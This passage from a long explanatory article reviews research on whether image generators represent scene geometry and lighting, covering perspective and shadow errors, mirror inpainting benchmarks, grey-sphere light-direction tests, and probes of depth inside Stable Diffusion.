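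The accurate tile joints on the floor also serve as a control, because a blurry decoder or some other late loss of detail that bent the counter's edges should have bent the joints too. The study has no similar control for the analyst's errors. Farid reports no real photographs marked in the same way, which would have shown how often photographs of real kitchens fail the test when a person picks the lines. In his later article, he notes that the analyst needs sharp features, such as the corner of a cube, to match an object with its shadow, and that when the lines are nearly parallel, a slight error in marking them moves the crossing point a long way.

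### Classifiers that receive only geometry

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues looked for the same kinds of error in hundreds of thousands of images. In the subtitle, they claim that image generators are ignorant of projective geometry "for now". They captioned real photographs of rooms and streets, generated new images from the captions, and trained classifiers to tell the generated images from the photographs.

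A classifier can often recognise a generated image by its texture or colour, without using perspective. To remove these clues, Sarkar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels and used it as a filter. It was right 97 percent of the time on indoor scenes from the generator Kandinsky 3. They kept the images it misclassified and those on which it did no better than chance. The second group contained 13,840 of the 315,000 generated indoor images.

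They then trained three more classifiers without giving them any pixels. One received the outlines of objects and their shadows, and another the straight line segments in the image. The third received a perspective field, which maps how each part of the picture is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

Sarkar and colleagues report each classifier's AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier will rate a randomly chosen generated image as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On the indoor images where the filter scored 0.51, the line classifier scored 0.82.

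These scores show that generated images differ from photographs in their lines and shadows, but not that the differences are errors. An AUC of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82 percent of generated images contain impossible geometry. The classifiers were trained only to tell real images from generated ones, and a physically possible image can have an unusual number of lines or an unusual camera angle. If a generator tended to show rooms from eye level, facing the far wall straight on, a classifier could learn that pattern.

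The paper's supplement contains evidence that generators' habits matter. Sarkar and colleagues tried crude statistics such as the number of line segments, their average length and the number of shadows. None of these measures whether lines meet where they should, yet they separated real from generated images with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75. The researchers point out that their own classifiers did better. But a larger network could also be better at recognising framing, so the gap doesn't show how much of the classifiers' performance comes from detecting broken geometry.

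The classifiers trained on Kandinsky images also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which suggests a shared fault. They did not work well on images from DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd's images could recognise them, but it transferred poorly to the other generators. The rules of perspective are the same for every generator, so a classifier that had learned to detect perspective errors should have transferred both to and from DeepFloyd, unless the generators make very different errors.

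The best evidence for real errors comes from heat maps that show which parts of an image most influenced a classifier's decision. In several street scenes, the highlighted areas contain cars whose shadows point in different directions, and in some rooms they contain a crooked window or ceiling line. These are real mistakes, but they come from selected examples, and the paper describes some of the other highlighted problems as plausible but hard to confirm. The classifiers probably use both geometric errors and the generators' habits, such as framing. Tests on computer-rendered rooms that copy a generator's framing but have exact perspective could separate the two, because a classifier that detects broken geometry should accept those rooms as real.

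Other automatic tests face the same difficulty. For each kind of physical error in its test images, *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) names a shortcut for detecting the error without judging the physics. For example, a shadow moved to point the wrong way may leave a visible boundary where it was pasted.

### Has "for now" expired?

The generators in these two studies are several years old. In December 2025, *ControlVP*, by Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, still described inconsistent vanishing points as a problem in leading models, and introduced a tool that redraws a building after the user traces where its edges should run. But its examples came from models that were no longer new (DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and, for one video frame, Sora).

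In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) removed one object's shadow from each of 458 real photographs and had image-editing models put a shadow back. The instructions didn't give the shadow's direction, so the models had to infer it from the rest of the photograph. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and answers in text, then reported whether the new shadow fell left, right or downward in the picture.

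| Image editor | Shadow in the correct one of three directions |
|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 79.0% |
| gpt-image-2 | 73.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 61.0% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

These figures are probably a little low, because the VLM also misreads some real shadows. When three people judged the FLUX pictures without knowing the answer, they found the shadow direction correct in 86 percent of scenes. Students in the study's human baseline were right about as often when they had to work out the direction of a missing shadow.

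So current editors do take the light in a scene into account, at least roughly. But three directions are a very coarse scale. On a sunny street all the shadows point more or less the same way, and an editor could pass most of the time by copying the direction of the nearest one. Farid's test is stricter, since his lines have to meet at a point, and DALL-E 2's cubes might well have passed a test with three directions. (Researchers have measured lighting direction more finely by having models paint grey spheres into photographs.)

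Morita and colleagues also found that relying on a VLM to check shadows is risky. They showed models two versions of a photograph, one with the correct shadow and one with the object and its shadow mirrored. People chose the correct version 91 percent of the time. The open models averaged 51 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the best proprietary model reached 63 percent.

Mirrors are harder than shadows because a reflection shows the scene from another viewpoint, and much of what it shows is outside the picture. *MirrorWorld*, a 2026 study of reflections in video, flips the visible part of the frame and pastes it into the mirror. This supplies content for only 16 percent of the mirror's pixels on average, and even those rarely line up with the correct view. Reflections are also very sensitive to the mirror's angle. Turning a mirror by 5 degrees turns the reflected view by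 10, while a brick wall turned by 5 degrees looks almost the same.

Basson, Vainer and colleagues (2026), in *Fill My Mirror*, blanked out the mirrors in 50 real photographs and had models fill them in. This is a better test than asking for a picture with a mirror, because the reflection has to match objects already in the photograph, such as a bed or door. A model that generates the whole scene can produce one with an easy reflection. FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit produced attractive reflections, but furniture and doors in them were often distorted or misplaced. Qwen-Image-Edit sometimes left the mirror unfilled.

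The error scores are harder to interpret than the pictures. Basson and colleagues compared each filled mirror with the original photograph, counting only the parts of the reflection that the visible scene determines. Converted from their scale, the typical error in brightness was about 21 percent of the full range for FLUX.1 Fill and 31 percent for Qwen-Image-Edit. Their own method estimates the depth of the room, calculates where each visible object should appear in the mirror and uses FLUX.1 Fill for the rest. Its error was about 19 percent, only slightly lower than that of FLUX.1 Fill alone. Either the estimated depth was poor or the score is not very sensitive to geometry, so we can't use it to judge how far wrong the generators are. The test also doesn't cover the newest image models, as FLUX.1 Fill dates from 2024.

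Hu, Bell and Zheng's *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests the newest models on 801 difficult prompts. One group of prompts covers physical consistency, including optics and gravity, and another covers three-dimensional reasoning, including perspective. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement in its prompt.

| System | Physical consistency | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 13.8% | 9.9% |
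| Nano Banana Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 25.6% | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues chose prompts that leading models had failed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary pictures. Many of the prompts also require several things at once, so a failure may not be a perspective error. GPT-6 Astra, in the last row, still failed about three quarters of the prompts, even though code can draw exact perspective.

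GPT-Image-2.5's success on physical consistency tripled when a language model rewrote the prompts to spell out what the picture should contain, so many of its failures there came from not working out what the original prompt implied. On spatial and 3D reasoning, its score fell by about 6 points with the rewritten prompts. That fall may be chance, because its score in one category moved by 7 points when Hu and colleagues ran it twice on the original prompts. But the lack of any gain fits the idea that exact spatial relations are hard to put into words.

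What was true "for now" is therefore no longer true of the rough direction of shadows, which good editors get right about four times in five. It is still true of mirrors, although the evidence comes from slightly older models. None of the 2026 studies repeats the precise test that DALL-E 2 failed in all 25 kitchens, which checks whether the lines of a counter and a floor have consistent perspective. Repeating Farid's study on a current model would take an afternoon with a ruler, and a larger version need not rely on hand-drawn lines. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) proposes an automatic measure for video, which compares the vanishing point of an object's motion with that of the lines in the background. A large angle between them means that the object is sliding over the scene rather than moving within it.

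### Do these errors show that a model does not understand the world?

In a 2025 TED talk, Farid explained false shadows by saying that "AI fundamentally doesn't model the physics and geometry of the world", according to PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated 'Photo'*. He was more cautious in his 2022 paper, where he credited DALL-E 2 with some basic understanding of perspective.

Forensic analysts hardly need to know why a generated image has perspective errors. A camera cannot produce a picture of a kitchen with two horizons, so a picture that has two is not an unaltered photograph. To conclude that the generator lacks a world model, we must also assume that a system with one would get such details right.

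People are a counterexample, because they evidently represent a room well enough to walk through it without being able to check where its shadows should fall. In his 2005 essay *The artist as neuroscientist*, the vision scientist Patrick Cavanagh pointed out that painters have long used impossible shadows and reflections without viewers noticing. Nightingale, Wade, Farid and Watson tested this directly in *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?* (2019), which Farid cites as evidence that human vision is not very sensitive to such errors. He also recalls riding the subway as a student, seeing other passengers reflected in the window and looking for them in the wrong place, a mistake that doesn't imply he had no model of the subway car.

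Overlooking an error is different from making one, but people also make these errors. Most adults cannot draw a kitchen in correct perspective, and painters worked for centuries without using a single vanishing point, though they could find their way around a room as well as anyone. A better objection to comparing generators with people is that a generator is trained on far more photographs than any painter has seen, all of them geometrically exact, and is built only to produce images. Even so, a counter edge that is 15 pixels off, like a misplaced ball, adds little to the error that training reduces. If developers also tune a model toward pictures that people prefer, the tuning won't correct mistakes that people don't see.

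By the standard in the first section's table, an error is strong evidence only if a coherent system would rarely make it, so the size of the error matters. A system with an approximate model of the room could easily misplace a vanishing point by 15 pixels, so the errors in the kitchen images are fairly weak evidence against a world model in general. They are strong evidence against the more specific idea that DALL-E 2 calculated its pictures from one exact three-dimensional scene, as 3D animation software does, because such software would have put the floor and the counter on the same horizon every time.

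The mirror errors are stronger evidence against a coherent world model, because people notice when the toy in the mirror is plainly not the toy in front of it. Of DALL-E 2's 25 reflections, 22 were wrong in that obvious way. Farid guessed that the training data contained few mirrors. That would explain the failure, but it would also suggest that DALL-E 2 was not working out reflections from the positions of objects, since a system that did so would not need many examples of each kind of scene.

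These failures don't settle what the network represents before it generates an image. Anand Bhattad, one of Sarkar's co-authors, argued in a 2025 talk that generators learn the depth of a scene and the orientation of its surfaces without being taught to, but still produce inconsistent shadows and several vanishing points. If he is right, image generators may resemble the taxi model, which contained a map it did not reliably use. Researchers have looked for such information inside Stable Diffusion.

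## Grey spheres placed in photographs: measuring whether image models get the light right

Researchers can learn a good deal about how accurately a network represents a scene without looking inside it if the test has a numerical answer, such as the direction of light. Morita and colleagues sorted painted shadows into only three directions, so a shadow 5 degrees out and one 40 degrees out could both count as correct. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) had 16 image models paint matt grey spheres into photographs of real rooms, worked out from the shading where each model had put the light, and measured the error in degrees.

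### Why a grey sphere reveals the light

A matt surface scatters light evenly, so its brightness depends on how squarely it faces the light and not on where the viewer stands. On the side facing a single distant light, the brightness at any point is

I = L·N + A

Here N is the direction the surface faces, L is an arrow pointing toward the light whose length gives the light's strength, and A is the background light. The product L·N is largest where the surface faces the light directly. It shrinks with the cosine of the angle between L and N and reaches zero at 90 degrees, where the shaded side begins.

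A sphere has a patch facing every direction on the viewer's side, and each patch's position in the picture shows which way it faces. On a sphere with a radius of 100 pixels, the patch 50 pixels to the right of the centre faces 30 degrees to the right of the camera, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. If that patch is the brightest, the light is 30 degrees to the right. If the light is behind the sphere, the brightest patch is out of sight, but the edge of the shaded side still shows the light's direction. An analyst could get the same information from a chair, but would need to know its exact shape.

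Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied this idea to DALL-E 2. He compared 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden with 50 photographs of real ones, describing the light on each sphere with nine numbers to allow for several sources. The typical lighting in the two sets agreed well, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Farid then generated ten pictures of gardens with several spheres and compared the spheres within each picture. Here the agreement was weaker, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69, and the largest differences were in how far the light came from in front or behind.

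In a later article, *Photo forensics from lighting environments*, Farid describes such inconsistency as a fairly fundamental limitation of models that have no explicit 3D model of the world. The 2022 figures support this only weakly. The 0.80 compares medians over 50 pictures, in which individual errors largely cancel out, while the lower figures compare single spheres. As in his perspective study, Farid also had no control, which here would have been photographs of several real spheres together. And because DALL-E 2 generated the gardens, there was no correct lighting to compare its spheres with.

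### How Giroux and colleagues ran the test

Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues had already taken photographs that do have a correct answer, for *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (2019). They photographed more than 1,000 indoor scenes with the room lights off and the blinds shut, taking 25 pictures of each. A motorised flash pointed in a different direction for each picture, usually toward a wall or the ceiling, and the bright patch it made there became the main light. Each picture includes a grey sphere and a chrome sphere.

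Giroux and colleagues kept 23,023 of these pictures and hid both spheres under flat grey discs. They prompted each model to paint two matt grey spheres over the discs, with shading that responded to the light in the scene. The model therefore had to infer the light from the rest of the room, such as its shadows and bright walls.

To find the light's direction, a program cut out the painted sphere and rendered an artificial one next to it. In 1,500 small steps, it adjusted the artificial sphere's lighting and material until the two spheres matched as closely as possible. It had to adjust the material because some models painted shiny spheres despite the prompt. The researchers then compared the fitted light with the light on the real grey sphere, which is slightly glossy and so has a highlight. A highlight appears where the surface faces halfway between the camera and the light, so if it is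 on a patch facing 20 degrees to the left of the camera, the light is 40 degrees to the left.

### The errors in degrees

The table gives the median error for eight of the 16 models, including the best two and the worst three.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill | November 2024 | 12 | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 6 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | January 2026 | 9 | 15.7° |
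| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 32 | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | January 2026 | 4 | 16.7° |
| HiDream | July 2025 | 17 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 17 | 28.2° |
| SD 3.5 | October 2024 | 8 | 34.8° |

Neither newer nor larger models did clearly better. FLUX.1 Fill was more accurate than the three FLUX.2 models that succeeded it, and the largest FLUX.2 model was less than one degree more accurate than the smallest, despite having eight times as many parameters. Giroux and colleagues ran the FLUX.2 models, SD 3.5 and Hunyuan 2.1 with parameters compressed to 8 bits, but ran the two most accurate models at 16 bits, which may explain part of the gap between generations. However, HiDream also ran at 16 bits and came third from last.

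Chance and prompt wording are unlikely to explain the differences. The researchers ran ten models with several random seeds, and most gave much the same result each time. They also tested four models with three other prompts, one of which was just "two grey spheres", and found no significant change in accuracy.

The fitting method also introduces error. On computer-rendered spheres, it missed the true light direction by a median of 2.6 degrees. On the real grey spheres, its estimate differed from the direction given by the highlight by 9.4 degrees, so even a perfectly painted sphere might appear to be off by about 9 degrees. If this error is independent of the model's, FLUX.1 Fill's own error would be only about 6.5 degrees (√(11.4² − 9.4²)). As a check that required no fitting, the researchers also directly compared the pattern of brightness on the real and painted spheres, and the same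 models did best.

Accuracy depended heavily on the direction of the light. Excluding the three worst models, the typical error was about 12 degrees for light from the front, 20 to 23 degrees for light from the left or right, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind. The side-lit results are good evidence that the models take the room into account. The light in those cases came from at least 45 degrees to the side, so a model that ignored the room and always lit the sphere from the front would have been off by at least 45 degrees every time.

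The models did tend to paint the light too near the middle, though. In the median model, for every 10 degrees that the painted light moved to the side, the real light moved about 18. A model that can't locate the light exactly might reasonably place it nearer the middle, as Murmann and colleagues found when they trained a network to predict the light in these rooms. But a model that correctly accounted for how often light comes from each direction in this dataset would not place it quite so near the middle. When it painted light 20 degrees to the side, the real light would average 20 degrees, rather than the median model's 36.

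The models therefore seem biased toward frontal light compared with the actual lighting in these rooms. They may have learned this bias from photographs, because, as Farid points out, photographers usually keep the light behind the camera so that their subject isn't in shadow. A system with a coherent model of light could learn the same bias from the same photographs, so the bias is only weak evidence that the models lack one.

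### Two spheres in one room

Image editors learn to make an inserted object blend in, and a model can do much of this by copying the colours around it. The models in this test were good at colour, with every median colour error below the level at which two greys look like different colours. But matching colours would only tint the sphere, and would not determine which side should be bright.

Giroux and colleagues used the second sphere to test whether the models accounted for where the light was in the room. Suppose the flash lights up a patch of wall 2 metres in front of one sphere. A second sphere 1 metre to the side receives that light from a direction about 27 degrees different. The researchers measured this difference between the two real spheres in each photograph and compared it with the difference between the two painted ones. For 12 of the 16 models, the median discrepancy was 5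 degrees or less. SD 3.5 made the difference 13 degrees too large, and SD 2.0 Inpaint made it 7 degrees too small. The researchers conclude that most models infer the lighting of the whole scene, because blending each sphere into its immediate surroundings could not produce the right change.

This is probably true of the better models, but the test has two weaknesses. The discrepancies are signed, so a model that was 20 degrees too high half the time and 20 degrees too low the other half would have a median near zero. The comparison also ignores which way the light turned from one sphere to the other. Random errors alone would make two painted spheres differ, even if the model used the same light for both. That could explain why SD 3.5, the least accurate model overall, also showed too much variation. A stricter test would check whether the light on the second sphere had turned in the correct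 direction.

### Would anyone notice?

*Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies* (Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues, 2010) tested whether 55 people could look at pictures of eight rendered objects and find the one lit from a different direction. People did about as well as chance when the difference was 20 degrees or less, or up to 30 degrees with frontal light. With photographs of real objects, they began to notice the difference at 30 to 40 degrees. Fifteen of the 16 models have a median error below 30 degrees, so most of their mistakes would probably go unnoticed.

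These thresholds are only a rough guide. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues deliberately left out strong cast shadows, which make wrong lighting easier to spot. Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015), in *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, tested pictures of buildings and found no fixed threshold. In several cases people easily noticed an error of 30 degrees, while in others they missed much larger ones. Wrong lighting may be more obvious on a building's flat walls than on a rounded object.

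Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train models to make attractive pictures rather than physically accurate ones, which would explain why lighting hasn't improved along with everything else. Tuning a model to people's preferences would not correct lighting errors that people can't see, just as it would not correct misplaced vanishing points.

A separate test supports the idea that an image can look plausible while its lighting is wrong. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of photographs of indoor scenes, with a lamp on in one and off in the other. They gave six image editors one photograph from each pair, asked them to switch the lamp on or off, and compared the result with the other photograph. The best editor, Nano Banana Pro, matched the real lighting closely. GPT Image 1.5 had nearly three times as much error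 when switching the lamp on and tied for last place overall, even though a benchmark that uses a VLM to judge plausibility ranks it first in most categories. Küchler and colleagues also had two VLMs choose between the real photograph and an edit by another model, Flux 2 Max. The VLMs chose the real photograph only 25 and 28 percent of the time. Tuning a model to score well with such judges could easily make its lighting less accurate.

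But this doesn't show that developers have traded accuracy for looks. Google's two Nano Banana models have the highest public ratings the researchers list for editors in the sphere test, and they were also among the most accurate. The models also did worst with light from behind, where the viewers in the 2010 study were quicker to notice a mistake, although Tan and colleagues did not find the same effect outdoors. Perhaps no one has trained these models for accurate light, and they learn as much about it as filling in pictures requires. Running the sphere test on one model before and after its developers tuned it to people's preferences would help separate the two explanations.

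### What an error in degrees can show

The sphere test covers only indoor scenes with one main light, so the results may not apply to sunlight or to rooms with several lamps. It also excludes pictures from which the program could not extract a sphere. The program succeeded on about 94 percent of FLUX.1 Fill's pictures but only 16 percent of Hunyuan 2.1's, which were often too noisy to use. Excluding the failures is reasonable for testing whether a model represents light, because a model can fail to paint a clean sphere for other reasons. But if the excluded spheres also had worse lighting, the published results understate the weaker models' errors.

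Measuring the error in degrees avoids having to choose a pass mark. The typical sphere from every model would fail with a limit of 10 degrees and pass with a limit of 35 degrees. Neither limit would separate FLUX.1 Fill from SD 3.5, or show that both the side and the height of the light affect how well a model does.

The error also sets a minimum on how accurately a model represents the light in the room. FLUX.1 Fill painted the light to within about 11 degrees in half of its usable pictures. The flat disc it painted over contained no information about the light, so the model must have had information at least that accurate from elsewhere. A large error doesn't set a maximum, because SD 3.5 may have represented the light more accurately than it painted it.

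## Depth maps found inside Stable Diffusion

Finding out whether SD 3.5 represented the light better than it rendered it would require reading the network's internal activations. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) read the activations of an older model from the same family, Stable Diffusion v1.4, to look for a simpler property than light, the distance to objects in the scene. The model had learned from captioned pictures, without depth measurements. Two of the three researchers later co-wrote the definition of a world model illustrated by the robot vacuum cleaner, and their earlier study tests most of that definition's conditions.

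### Reading depth with a linear probe

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and recorded the model's activations. They removed offensive or badly distorted pictures, flat ones such as comic art, and those without a clear foreground object, which left 617. An invented scene has no true depth to measure, so they took their labels from two other networks. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel in a finished picture, and TRACER outlines the object that stands out most.

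They concentrated on the model's 16 self-attention layers, where each part of the picture can draw on information from every other part. Some of these layers divide the picture into 16 by 16 cells and describe each cell with 1,280 numbers, a₁ to a₁₂₈₀. A linear probe estimates a cell's depth by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

depth = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀a₁₂₈₀

Each probe uses the same weights for every cell of every picture. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights to the MiDaS depth maps of 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371. They trained a separate probe for each layer and step, both for depth and for distinguishing foreground from background.

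In the table, the foreground score is twice the area shared by the probe's outline and TRACER's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The depth error is in relative units and is useful only for comparison.

| Source of the activations | Foreground, step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
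| Its autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained copy of the network | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. In one example, the probe outlined the foreground object at step 2. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS, working from the partly denoised picture, failed until step 11. MiDaS was trained on clean photographs, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it still shows that Stable Diffusion determines the rough layout of a scene before most of the detail.

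### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. For instance, a network might separate floors from walls by their different textures, and a probe could recover depth from that distinction even if nothing later in the network depended on depth.

The probe's accuracy may also come partly from the probe itself. With enough numbers to choose from, it can find a pattern that predicts depth by accident. The usual check is to test a probe on an untrained network, whose random weights still pass along some of the input. If the probe did equally well there, its accuracy would not show that the network had learned anything about depth from training. In this study, the probe did far worse on the untrained network.

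Researchers can also train the probe on wrong labels, such as another picture's depth map. A good score would mean that the probe had memorized its training examples or learned patterns common to most pictures, such as the ground being nearest at the bottom. Chen and colleagues did not run this control. Memorizing is unlikely to explain their probe's score, because it had only 1,280 weights to fit about 63,000 cells and they tested it on new pictures. But the control would have helped measure how much of the score came from typical layouts.

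The autoencoder encodes the same picture but does no denoising, so it serves as a baseline for testing whether depth and the foreground object were already easy to read from the denoising network's input. By the last step, a probe could find the foreground object fairly well from the autoencoder's activations, but not the depth. The denoising network had therefore made depth much easier to read.

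### Moving an object by changing the activations

To find out whether the network used this information, Chen and colleagues changed it. They shifted the foreground outline of a test picture by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a frame 512 pixels wide. They then generated the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five steps, they paused at selected layers, adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and let the network continue.

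The object usually moved. Over 1,855 trials, five for each test picture, the median overlap between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. The researchers also shifted the whole depth map by changing the activations in the first three steps. The new picture's depth then differed from the target by 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture. The probe's own error was about 0.5, so 0.63 is close to the best one could expect.

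Moving the object by changing the activations is stronger evidence than reading depth from them, because the prompt and the noise stayed the same. If the network had ignored the part of the activations that the probe reads, changing that part would not have moved the object to the chosen place. Random damage to the activations could also have changed the picture, but it probably would not have put the object in five different chosen positions.

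These trials show that Stable Diffusion uses an internal layout, but not that the layout is three-dimensional, because shifting a depth map sideways mostly moves things around the frame. Chen and colleagues tested distance more directly in a smaller experiment. They copied an object within the encoded depth map and set the copy progressively further back. A second object appeared in the picture and receded, in some cases becoming blurred like the background of a photograph. The object's smaller size is weak evidence that the network represents distance, because they had also shrunk the copy in the depth map, but the network added the blur itself. They made these examples by hand and gave no overall success rate.

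*Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) reports an intervention through the text input, using a learned artificial word that changes the viewpoint from which Stable Diffusion draws a scene.

### Surfaces, shadows and hidden parts

A scene model would need more than depth. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, tested Stable Diffusion for seven properties by giving it real photographs with some noise added. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to answer a yes-or-no question about two regions, such as whether one is the other's shadow. They ran the same test on DINOv2, a network that learns to describe images but cannot generate them, and on VQGAN, an older image generator. Scores are AUCs in percent, so guessing gives 50.

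| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one further away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Is one the other's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Does one support the other? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Are their planes perpendicular? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
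| Are they the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

The near-perfect depth score is less impressive than it looks, because Zhan and colleagues tested only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The weaker scores for hidden objects and materials don't prove that the information is missing, since a more complex probe might find it. DINOv2 matches Stable Diffusion on almost every test but can't generate images, so a high score doesn't by itself show how a generator makes its pictures.

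Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, adapted Stable Diffusion to draw maps of a scene. They kept its original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, that amount to 0.17 percent of the model. Given a photograph, the adapted network produced a map of depth, shading, surface colour without the lighting, or surface normals (the directions that surfaces face). *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (2023) had reported the same kinds of map in StyleGAN, an earlier type of generator.

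With 4,000 training pictures, the adapted network's surface normals were off by 20.3 degrees on average. Omnidata, a specialist network trained on more than 12 million examples, was off by 18.9 degrees. A linear probe did much worse, at 28.5 degrees, perhaps because the information is spread across layers. Du and colleagues emphasise that 250 pictures are enough to produce recognisable maps, but the adapted network's error with that many was still 27.7 degrees.

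An adapter changes the network, so training one could have taught the network something new. As a control, Du and colleagues trained the same adapters on a network with random weights, and these failed. The adapters therefore depend on what the generator had learned, but the generator may not have already held a map of surface directions. Features for recognising walls and furniture might be enough for an adapter to learn such a map quickly. The researchers say it is unclear how generators use the information when they make pictures.

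### Geometry in newer generators

Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, did something similar with Google's Nano Banana Pro. They mixed a small share of depth, surface and object-outlining tasks into its normal training data and called the result Vision Banana. Asked for depth, it paints a picture in which each colour stands for a distance in metres. The colours run along a fixed path from black to white, and an object d metres away gets the colour at the position

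f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

along it. An object 1 metre away is 17 percent of the way along and one 10 metres away is 75 percent, so nearby distances get most of the colours. A program can convert the painted colours back into metres.

Across four datasets, Vision Banana put 92.9 percent of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true distance, slightly more than the 91.8 percent of the specialist model Depth Anything 3. It had no information about the camera, and its depth training used only computer-rendered scenes. On a set of driving scenes it did much worse, with 64 percent against 84 percent for another specialist. In human comparisons, its ordinary pictures were about as good as Nano Banana Pro's. Gabeur and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that the original model already had the necessary representations and that the extra training only taught it how to present them.

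The extra training may have done more than that. Google has not released the model or its data, but Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (*Open Vision Banana*, 2026) repeated the approach on the open model FLUX.2 klein. They retrained the whole transformer on 2.1 million training pairs, including ordinary image-generation examples. On one set of indoor photographs, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions both had an average error of 19.9 degrees in surface direction. Adding training data from some of the benchmarks, along with other changes, cut the error to about 13 degrees. Because the scores depend so much on the later training, they are a poor measure of what the generator had learned before it.

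Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, avoided this problem by leaving video generators unchanged and training a separate network to read their activations. From four frames of a real clip, this network had to recover the camera's movement and the position in space of every visible point. On cluttered scenes, the position error was 1.05 with activations from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 (the model that drew the floating basketball) and 1.38 with Fast3R, a network built for 3D reconstruction that had not trained on those scenes. Fast3R was slightly better on single objects, which it had trained on.

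The reading network was a small transformer that could do some geometry of its own. To test how much this mattered, Huang and colleagues gave it DINOv2's activations for each frame separately. The error rose to 2.81, so Wan2.1 must have combined information across frames. The best results came from the middle layers, as Zhan and colleagues had found with Stable Diffusion, and from early steps, though not the very first. Generated video still breaks the geometry that the models' activations seem to contain. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* (2026) describes objects that drift as the camera moves, and a street lamp that appears when the camera returns to a place where there had been none.

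### Why perspective can still go wrong

Sarkar and colleagues, who knew of the three 2023 studies, trained classifiers to recognise generated images by geometry alone. They concluded that generators can't fully translate the understanding reported in those studies into accurate pictures. The gap persists in current models. Nano Banana Pro, the basis of Vision Banana, passed only 11 percent of the deliberately difficult spatial prompts in *GenOlympiad*.

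The autoencoder is one possible cause of the geometric errors. *Pixel-Perfect Depth with Semantics-Prompted Diffusion Transformers* (2025) passed correct depth maps through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, and stray points appeared along the edges of objects. Using 16 numbers per cell instead of 4 did not remove them. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also attributes distorted local geometry and damaged edges to compressed latents. These local errors could make the edge of a counter ragged, but the counters in Farid's kitchens had clean edges that pointed the wrong way.

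Imprecision is a better explanation. In the kitchen measured in pixels, the counter's vanishing point was 15 pixels too high. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the formula fb/c gives a tilt of 15/1,000, or less than one degree. Vision Banana's median error in surface direction is about 9 degrees in indoor scenes. Errors may partly cancel out over a large flat surface, and a network may hold more information than anyone has extracted from it. Still, a representation could pass every test in this section and be far too coarse to keep a counter parallel to the floor.

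Okumura and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their work on a correction tool. They marked where building edges should converge in 250 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Before correction, 91 percent of the vanishing points were within 10 degrees of the right direction, but only 61 percent were within 3 degrees. The measure is generous because it counts only the closest of the vanishing points the software detects.

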